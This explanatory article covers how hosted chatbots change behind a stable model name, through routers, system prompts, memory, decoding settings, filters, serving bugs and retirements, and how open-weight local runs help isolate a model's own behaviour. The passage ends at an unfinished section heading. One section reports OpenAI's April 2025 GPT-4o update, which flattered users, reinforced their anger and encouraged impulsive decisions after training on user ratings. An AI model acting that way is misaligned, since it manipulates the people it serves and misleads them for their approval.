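# Using locally run open-weight models to tell a model's own behaviour from changes made by chatbot providers

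## What a hosted chatbot consists of, and what belongs to the model

A hosted chatbot is a chat service that runs on its provider's machines, such as the ChatGPT website or the Claude app. It is built on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and its architecture (the layout of the calculation). The provider adds product layers around the model, such as hidden instructions, stored facts about the user, software that picks between models, search and other tools, filters, and default settings. The provider can change any of these without notice, and users see only the effect on the answers, which may become shorter, more cautious or wrong.

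Researchers who want to know whether the model or its surroundings caused such a change can sometimes use an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and enough code to run the model, though often not the training data. Examples include gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone with sufficient hardware can download the files and do a local run, which means running the model on hardware and software they control. How much researchers can learn from a local run depends on how much happens to a message in the hosted product.

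### One message, from the text box to the reply

When a user types "What is 2 + 2?" into ChatGPT, the service first has to select a model to answer. Often a router, software that chooses between several models, does this. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. The choice can change mid-conversation. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained that the service had begun to send some messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model, one message at a time. As William Falcon of the company Lightning AI pointed out to Fortune (2025), nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4 already had a router.

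Paying users now have more control over which model answers them, but the name they pick does not fully determine it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from December 2026, the menu entry "Latest" leads to GPT-6.2 for some accounts and to GPT-6 for others. "GPT-6" itself means GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. A user who reaches a usage limit may get another model for the rest of the conversation. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a new version, while a snapshot is a dated version that the provider intends to keep fixed.

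Next the product adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message and often hidden from the user. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes one version for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the other versions private. DeepSeek has been more open. Its model card for R1-0528, which NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025) reprints, gives the official app's whole system prompt, two short sentences that name the assistant and its maker and give the date.

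Some hosted chatbots also have memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT may bring information from a user's past conversations into new ones, much as it does with custom instructions. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also curated memories from the chat history in the background, without the user asking, and OpenAI warns that what it draws from that history can change over time. The sources displayed beside a reply may not cover everything that shaped it. The model may therefore receive different text when two people type the same question, or when one person types it on two different days. Claude's search of past chats is easier to notice because it appears in the conversation as a tool call.

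Web search adds more text to the prompt. DeepSeek's app puts the user's question at the end of a long template, after the search results and a list of instructions. One instruction, for creative tasks, is to make the answer as long as possible. A user who switched on search and got a much longer essay could easily attribute the difference to the model.

The chat template, a fixed text format, determines how all this text is combined into a single sequence. In the format OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, a user's message consists of an opening marker, the word "user" to give the role, a marker that ends this header, the question, and a closing marker. The template then adds the beginning of an assistant message, which the model continues. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without this format. Templates differ between models and can also change how a model responds. In the non-thinking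 mode of DeepSeek's V3.1, the template ends with a tag that closes a reasoning passage before the model has written one, so the model goes straight to its answer.

Serving software, meaning the programs and hardware settings that carry out the calculation, then runs the sequence through the weights. Whoever prepares the model may quantise it, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. This can alter the outputs. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss's weights at 4.25 bits each before release, so the larger version, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card.

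The weights produce a probability for each possible next token, and decoding settings determine how the software picks one. The best-known setting is temperature, written τ. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the software draws it with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/τ), so a lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1 would have about 79 and 21 per cent at 0.3. In its app, DeepSeek ran R1-0528 at 0.6 and another model, V3-0324, at 0.3. When a paying developer requested a temperature of 1.0 for V3-0324, DeepSeek converted that to 0.3 as well.

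The provider may then filter the reply. When a customer runs R1-0528 on Microsoft's cloud, separate classification models check both the prompt and the reply for harmful content by default, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. OpenAI likewise distinguishes the protections it trained into GPT-5.6 from the real-time checks around it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation. A user who gets a refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the model's training or from one of these outside checks.

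### The reply as a draw from a distribution

These steps fit into one expression. Let *x* be the user's message and *y* the reply. Then *y* is a random draw from

P(*y* | *x*; W, T, S, M, D)

where W stands for the weights, T for the chat template, S for the system prompt (with any search results and tool instructions counted in), M for memory and D for the decoding settings. The template combines S, M and *x* into one context *c* = T(S, M, *x*). The model then extends *c* token by token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given *c* and the tokens before it. The router acts before all this, by choosing W. The filter acts after it and may replace *y* with something else. Serving software has no letter of its own here, though it too can shift the result.

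A change in any of these terms can produce the same change in *y*, which makes it hard for an outsider to identify the cause. Suppose a chatbot that used to answer a question about drug doses in four paragraphs now gives two sentences and the advice to ask a pharmacist. The provider may have trained new weights, or the router may have begun to send medical questions to a smaller model. The provider could have added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. The memory could hold a note that this user dislikes long answers. A revised template might have switched off the reasoning passage, a decoding setting might cap the length, or a filter might have replaced the model's answer with a stock one. It is also possible that nothing changed, because two draws from the same distribution can differ at any temperature above zero.

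Changing one line of the system prompt can greatly change a model's scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how both models scored on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, when only the line that sets the reasoning level varied. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4 per cent of the problems on "low", 80.0 per cent on "medium" and 92.5 per cent on "high", with the same weights throughout. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 91.7 per cent on "high", well above gpt-oss-120b's score on "medium". Someone who saw the scores but not the reasoning levels could therefore rank either model above the other.

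### What counts as the model's own behaviour

Here, the model's own behaviour means the distribution over replies that fixed weights produce under a stated template, system prompt and decoding setting, with memory either empty or also stated. The distribution depends on these conditions. For example, gpt-oss-120b has no single score on AIME, because its performance varies with the reasoning level.

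The most basic system message that OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss tells the model that it is ChatGPT, gives it the current date and sets a reasoning level. What most people call the system prompt goes in a separate "developer" message after that. A local run "without a system prompt" may therefore still contain a system message, and its input will change every day unless the researcher fixes the date.

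This use of "model" is narrower than the common one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* observes that OpenAI's public account of GPT-5 includes routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options in what people take to be the model. OpenAI separated model from system more clearly with gpt-oss. It called its document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the models into their own systems, and it noted that some of those people would need to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

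The kind of access determines how many of the conditions a researcher can state. Besides using the chat product or running a model locally, a researcher can use the API, a paid programming interface through which software sends prompts to a hosted model. An endpoint is a named address at which a provider serves a model this way.

| Who sets it | Chat product | API | Local run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Provider; the user picks a label | Provider; the caller names a model | Researcher |
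| Chat template (T) | Provider | Usually the provider | Researcher |
| System prompt (S) | Provider, plus the user's custom instructions | Caller, plus anything the provider adds | Researcher |
| Memory (M) | Provider's software; the user can often turn it off | Mostly the caller | Researcher; empty by default |
| Decoding (D) | Provider | Caller, within limits | Researcher |
| Filter | Provider | Provider | None unless the researcher adds one |

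In the API column, control is split between the caller and the provider. Anthropic's changes to the system prompt of its apps do not reach its API, which removes one source of confusion. But the provider fixes some settings. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list "always-on adaptive thinking", a reasoning mode that callers cannot switch off. Chat users also have a little control. A temporary chat in ChatGPT uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins by default, which empties M, but the provider still controls nearly everything else.

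### Which conclusions each kind of access supports

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. They give ChatGPT in a browser as an example, and argue that closed models present researchers with three problems.

They call the first the versioning problem. A finding about a model is useful later only if its name still refers to the same thing, but providers update their systems and eventually retire them. Any term in the formula may have changed between one test and the next. Reporting the test date helps a little, mainly by showing readers when they should not expect the same result. A downloaded copy of the weights, by contrast, does not change.

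The credit assignment problem would remain even if the provider froze the whole system, because researchers observe only the system's overall behaviour and cannot tell how much of it comes from the weights. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable remedy at present for closed systems. Providers could offer one by hosting a bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. With open weights, researchers can run the model separately from the product.

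The information restriction problem is that a chat product returns only *y*, a single draw, while many questions are about P, the distribution it is drawn from. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater as a substitute. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the filling. Neither word may be the model's most probable output, so replies might never include either. Asking the chatbot to state the probabilities does not help much, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Running the model locally gives the full distribution.

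From these problems they derive a verdict for each kind of research goal:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: some system did this once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that can be checked | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: what a model does | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparison of models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
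| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

The top row matters for anyone who has caught a chatbot misbehaving. A saved conversation in which a hosted product gave dangerous advice shows that the product can do so, even without access to the weights. For harms to the public, Michaelov and colleagues recommend studying the systems that people actually use. But they limit what such a conversation can support. The claim that the chatbot "tends to" give dangerous advice goes beyond that one occasion and requires a stable system.

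Evaluation appears less affected in the table than in their argument, where credit assignment is a problem for it too. The two are compatible if the researcher evaluates only the product and makes no claim about the model inside it. The plain "yes" for explaining behaviour from outputs is harder to accept. Their checklist requires enough information about a model's design, including its training data, to rule out rival explanations, and many developers of open-weight models keep that data secret. A researcher with the weights of R1 can establish that they produce a certain answer under stated conditions, with no app around them, but the download may not contain the information needed to explain why training left them that way.

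## How a hosted chatbot changes while keeping its name

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse since its release that March. OpenAI denied degrading it, and outsiders had no good way to check. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there. He was more bothered by the lack of release notes, since developers could hardly build dependable software on a model that changed every few months without explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts of several such changes, often with dates and occasionally with numbers.

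### New weights

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. They sent both snapshots the same questions at a temperature of 0.1 with the default system prompt. One task was to think step by step about whether a number such as 17077 is prime, then answer yes or no. The paper's first version used 500 numbers, all prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labelled 97.6 per cent of them correctly in March and 2.4 per cent in June.

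Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test using only primes cannot distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that always says yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30, so the last digit did not show that the number was composite. The March GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the step-by-step answers and found that the models usually listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without doing the divisions. On this reading, GPT-4 could not do the task on either date, and only its default guess had changed.

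They argued that capability differs from behaviour in general, because a model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Developers pre-train each model once, over months, and its capabilities come mostly from this stage. They then fine-tune it regularly, which costs less and shapes how it responds. One would therefore expect behaviour to drift while capability stays about the same.

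In October 2023 Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, which sounds like a much smaller decline than the first version's. The underlying answers on the primes were the same, as their breakdown makes clear:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes labelled correctly | Composites labelled correctly | Overall |
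|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account almost perfectly. The March row fits it less well, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have got every composite wrong. But more than half of the composites in that range are even, which makes them easy to recognise. The two tests are consistent if the March snapshot recognised easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

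A second change was in how the models followed instructions. In March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent. In June the same request made almost no difference (51.0 per cent without it, 51.1 with it), because GPT-4 had stopped writing out any steps, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, and Chen and colleagues marked these replies as wrong. By June it mostly reasoned first, and its accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

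The study's coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent, but AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the June snapshot had begun to add text around its code, and that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that there was no evidence of lost capability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to get at it. They accepted that this is little help to someone whose software depends on the old prompt.

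Everyone in this dispute accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the change to fine-tuning, which would mean new weights, but they had to infer this from the model's replies.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, since its launch in May 2024. Each update involved new training, but the model kept the same name. In the last stage of this training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened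 the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI began rolling out this update, which it dates to 25 April, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So in less than a week, "GPT-4o" referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a corrective instruction, and then the old weights again. A user who compared Saturday's replies with early Monday's might have seen less flattery even though the weights were the same. Because the rollback was gradual, a conversation from 28 April could have come from either the new weights or the old ones.

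Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It later described the increase in sycophancy but did not quantify it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates.

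OpenAI has since recorded many of these changes in its *Model Release Notes*. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, which was supposed to improve the length of replies, after less than a week because automated monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content. In 2026 it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, each time keeping the name. The notes describe roughly what users can expect, such as fewer bullet points or fewer teasing phrases at the end of a reply, but seldom identify which part of the system OpenAI changed. One exception is an entry from 22 January 2026, whose title attributes a more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant to the system prompt, though the entry does not include the new wording.

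The same name can also refer to different versions of a model in different products. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats, with more factually reliable and more focused answers. It did not change the model in Codex (its programming tool) or Work (its agent for longer tasks). From then on, anyone reporting on "GPT-5.6 Sol" needed to name the product as well as the date.

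### Memory and other stored context

Memory can change a chatbot's answers for one user and nobody else. Suppose a woman mentions in spring that she is training for a marathon, and in autumn asks what to have for breakfast. If ChatGPT adds that remark to the prompt, the model will probably suggest more carbohydrates than it would to a stranger. She can get a different answer than she did before mentioning the marathon, even if the model's weights and her question are the same.

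There is little public evidence on how much memory changes a chatbot's behaviour. While investigating the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found some cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not say how many cases it found or compare the same prompts with memory on and off. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), who had long been suspicious of the feature, took OpenAI's remark to mean that memory may have contributed but was not definitely the cause. OpenAI had begun to draw on users' whole chat history in April 2025, the same month it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a user who noticed a change at the end of that month had at least two possible causes to consider and would have found it hard to separate them from outside.

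OpenAI has also kept changing what can enter the prompt. In July 2026 it raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. In August it made ChatGPT take more account of the user's local time, so the same question may now get a different answer at noon than at midnight. Since September, ChatGPT has been able to use newly connected health data by default whenever it seems relevant, without asking each time.

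Some of these changes affect settings that a careful tester would use. A project in ChatGPT, which is a folder of related chats, can draw either on the user's general memory or only on chats in the same project. Since August 2026 users have been able to change this setting for an existing project, but OpenAI warns that the change may take a few hours to take effect. A tester who changes it and repeats a question straight away could still get an answer based on the old setting. Temporary chats still leave memory out by default, but since 27 August 2026 a user can choose at the start to include memories, custom instructions and connected apps. A researcher who reports using a temporary chat now also has to report whether it included them.

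Comparing accounts gives a partial clue to why a chatbot changed. If one person's chatbot has changed but a new account still answers the old way, memory is a more likely cause than new weights. The clue is weaker when many people notice a change at once, because the provider may have altered the memory software for everyone.

### Routing

The name GPT-5 covered several models from its first day, in August 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI's documentation listed a fast model, a reasoning model, a smaller version of each, and a Pro version of the reasoning model. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. They complained of uneven answers and missed the older models that had disappeared from the menu. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied model routers, suspected but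 could not confirm that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined the answers, which would explain small contradictions.

OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router. It brought back GPT-4o for paying users and added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The technology news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI also began to show which model had written a reply when the user hovered over the regenerate button. That label would have helped with many of the complaints, but only for users who knew to look for it.

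The router changed which weights many people used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after GPT-5's launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. A comparison of ChatGPT's average answers in July and late August would therefore reflect a change in the mixture of models as well as any difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

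In September 2025, the router began to switch models for single emotional messages. The Decoder reported that users who inspected the service identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". One user's technical review found that this model also often received harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. A second model seemed to handle requests that might be illegal. These details come from users' own investigations, but they suggest that a researcher who asked ChatGPT about its persona or awareness that autumn, after a series of ordinary questions, may have been questioning a different model without knowing it.

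OpenAI changed the routing of distressed messages again within weeks. ChatGPT had been using reasoning models to answer messages that showed acute distress. On 3 October OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to respond better to distress, and that ChatGPT would now send it these messages if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. The same message, sent under the same menu choice, could therefore have reached a reasoning model in late September and GPT-5 Instant in late October.

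In December OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) traces this to a release note of 11 December. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to The Decoder, a person familiar with the matter gave a more commercial reason: reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. The withdrawal also ended the special handling of distressed messages on those plans, which OpenAI justified by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, so for a while automatic model switching depended on the user's plan.

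During 2026 OpenAI gradually dismantled the router for paying users too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI moved the Auto function into a settings panel in March. Around mid-year, ChatGPT could still switch a user who had chosen Instant to Thinking for a harder question, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not show a trace of brief reasoning. On 14 September OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, but it kept the right to switch models for safety.

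In October, OpenAI repeated on its help page that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. By late November, it had removed that sentence and the surrounding passage. Users cannot tell from this whether the practice ended or OpenAI just stopped describing it. On ChatGPT Business, a setting called "Higher intelligence" still controlled whether ChatGPT could add more thinking while Instant was selected.

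Usage limits also cause switches, which are especially likely to affect people who run tests. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the model that took over when a user reached the message limit for GPT-5.5 Instant. It did not appear in the menu, so users could not select it to learn how it behaved. Someone who asked 200 test questions in one sitting might have had the last ones answered by the smaller model, and might then have concluded that ChatGPT gets worse in long sessions. OpenAI lifted the limit on ordinary text chats for free users that August, but limits on thinking remain.

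Even without a router, a provider can move users to a new model by changing what a menu option refers to. In March 2026, "Latest" meant GPT-5.4. When OpenAI released GPT-6 in ordinary chats in October, it moved everyone who had chosen "Latest" to the new model, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. Aliases are supposed to work this way, and this change is the easiest to avoid, because users can choose a specific version as long as the menu still offers one.

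### Serving software

A good model can also give worse replies because of faults in how the provider runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which affected Claude between August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, aiming for the same quality on all of them.

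The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse replies to ordinary, shorter requests. From 5 August the fault affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which inadvertently misdirected many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) in this period had at least one message misdirected. The share of requests misdirected peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

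The faulty routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got poor responses for hours while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

Anthropic introduced the second fault on 25 August through a wrong setting on its Google chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted up to nine days, depending on the model, and did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

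The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's software draws from only the most probable tokens, keeping enough of them to reach a total probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. To save time, it used an approximate method to find these tokens across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had found a related problem. Some calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when it fixed the precision problem, without realising that the workaround had been hiding a deeper error in the approximate method. The method then sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for some models and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). The same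 prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the error could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

The weights, prompt and decoding settings in the previous section's formula could all have been correct while this happened, because the program failed to carry out the draw they specified. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as well.

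Anthropic runs benchmarks and tries changes on small groups of users first, but it did not notice the problem sooner because the benchmarks did not show it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If Claude normally scored 80 per cent on a test but only 40 per cent on misdirected requests, misdirecting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower its average by 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Misdirecting 16 per cent would lower it by 6.4 points, but the rate was that high only briefly. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's traffic change.

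Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also asked users to keep reporting odd replies, because their reports had helped it isolate the faults.

### Product settings

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain again. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denied deliberately making its models worse. After several weeks, it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the decline to three changes in the product around the model.

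On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium", because at "high" Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Its own tests had suggested only a slight loss of quality on most tasks, but users disagreed. Anthropic told them about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on the default, and on 7 April it restored "high".

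The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after a break. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. The program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

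Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and found that the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. It deleted the instruction on 20 April.

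Someone who used Opus 4.6 on default settings throughout would have gone through the following combinations in under seven weeks:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Fault that discards reasoning | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–16 April | High | No | No |
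| 16–20 April | High | No | Yes |

The fault also depended on the user's habits, since it appeared only after a break of more than an hour. Two people with the same model and program version could therefore disagree about whether it had got worse. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A user who compared the old model on the 15th with the new one on the 17th was comparing two sets of weights under two system prompts, and would have needed Anthropic's line-by-line test to separate their effects.

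According to Anthropic, none of this affected the API. The API in effect served as a control, because the same models had not declined when used without Claude Code's settings. The faults of August 2025, by contrast, also affected the API.

Estimates of the damage vary enormously. Nolan reported that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, presumably while more than one of the changes was active, whereas Anthropic's 3 per cent refers to one instruction on one evaluation. Nolan also cited the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, against 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference is poor evidence of a decline, and it compares two models, while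 the complaint was about one product over time.

Anthropic failed to reproduce the complaints at first, partly because many of its staff were using a test version of Claude Code instead of the one it had shipped. Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning fault harder to find, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The fault had passed code review and several layers of automated tests, none of which involved resuming a session left idle for an hour. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

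OpenAI made a similar mistake a few weeks earlier. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the "Standard" and "Light" levels because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" level by accident, so for 25 days subscribers who had asked for more thinking got less than before. OpenAI disclosed the error when it corrected it on 4 February. OpenAI also said that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models, so how long a model thinks can change even when its name and thinking level stay the same.

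### Retirement

In the end the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, and restored it for paying users after protests. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would go for good. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Even so, the name did not disappear everywhere at once:

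| Where people could use GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for paying users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, under the name `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions) on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, the original snapshot of May 2024 | Scheduled for 23 October 2026 |

The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models that the company has withdrawn or plans to withdraw.

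When OpenAI retired the model, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so a user who reopened a chat from 2025 and asked another question got an answer from a successor. The successor's input included the earlier replies, and it might well have imitated their style. A long transcript from that period can contain replies from two or more models, so a researcher who collects such transcripts from users needs the date of every message.

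OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, and at least three months for specialised variants, including the versions tuned for chat. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal reasons. Some developers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to negotiate this with the sales team, and OpenAI does not promise it to anyone, including researchers. The first GPT-5 snapshot, released in August 2025, is due to be shut down on 11 December 2026. Academic work can easily take those 16 months to get from the first experiment to publication.

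The notice periods do not help with versions that a provider withdraws because they went wrong. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about five days, so an outsider who read about it the following week could no longer test it there.

OpenAI has also been withdrawing the models tested in the prime-number study. According to OpenAI's list, it shut down the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and the March snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, and scheduled the June snapshot of GPT-4 to follow on 23 October. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the replies they received, so anyone can still recount the answers or score them differently. But Narayanan and Kapoor could support their objection in 2023 because both snapshots were still online and they could test them on 500 new numbers. Today, a critic who suspected that the June GPT-4 would have done well with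 a slightly different prompt could only search the saved replies.

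## Why testing through the API does not isolate the model

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on prime numbers through OpenAI's API, and many other researchers who study chatbots also use an API. It lets them automate their tests, write their own system prompt and avoid the memory and routing of the chat product. They often treat the results as facts about both the model itself and the chatbot that the public uses.

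The assumption that API results carry over to ChatGPT is separate from the assumption that the API serves the bare model. Comparing answers from ChatGPT and the API tests only the first. The answers could differ because ChatGPT adds something to a model that the API serves bare, or match because both add the same thing. Testing the second assumption requires other evidence, such as signs that an API endpoint changes over time or adds text of its own.

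### The same questions by two routes

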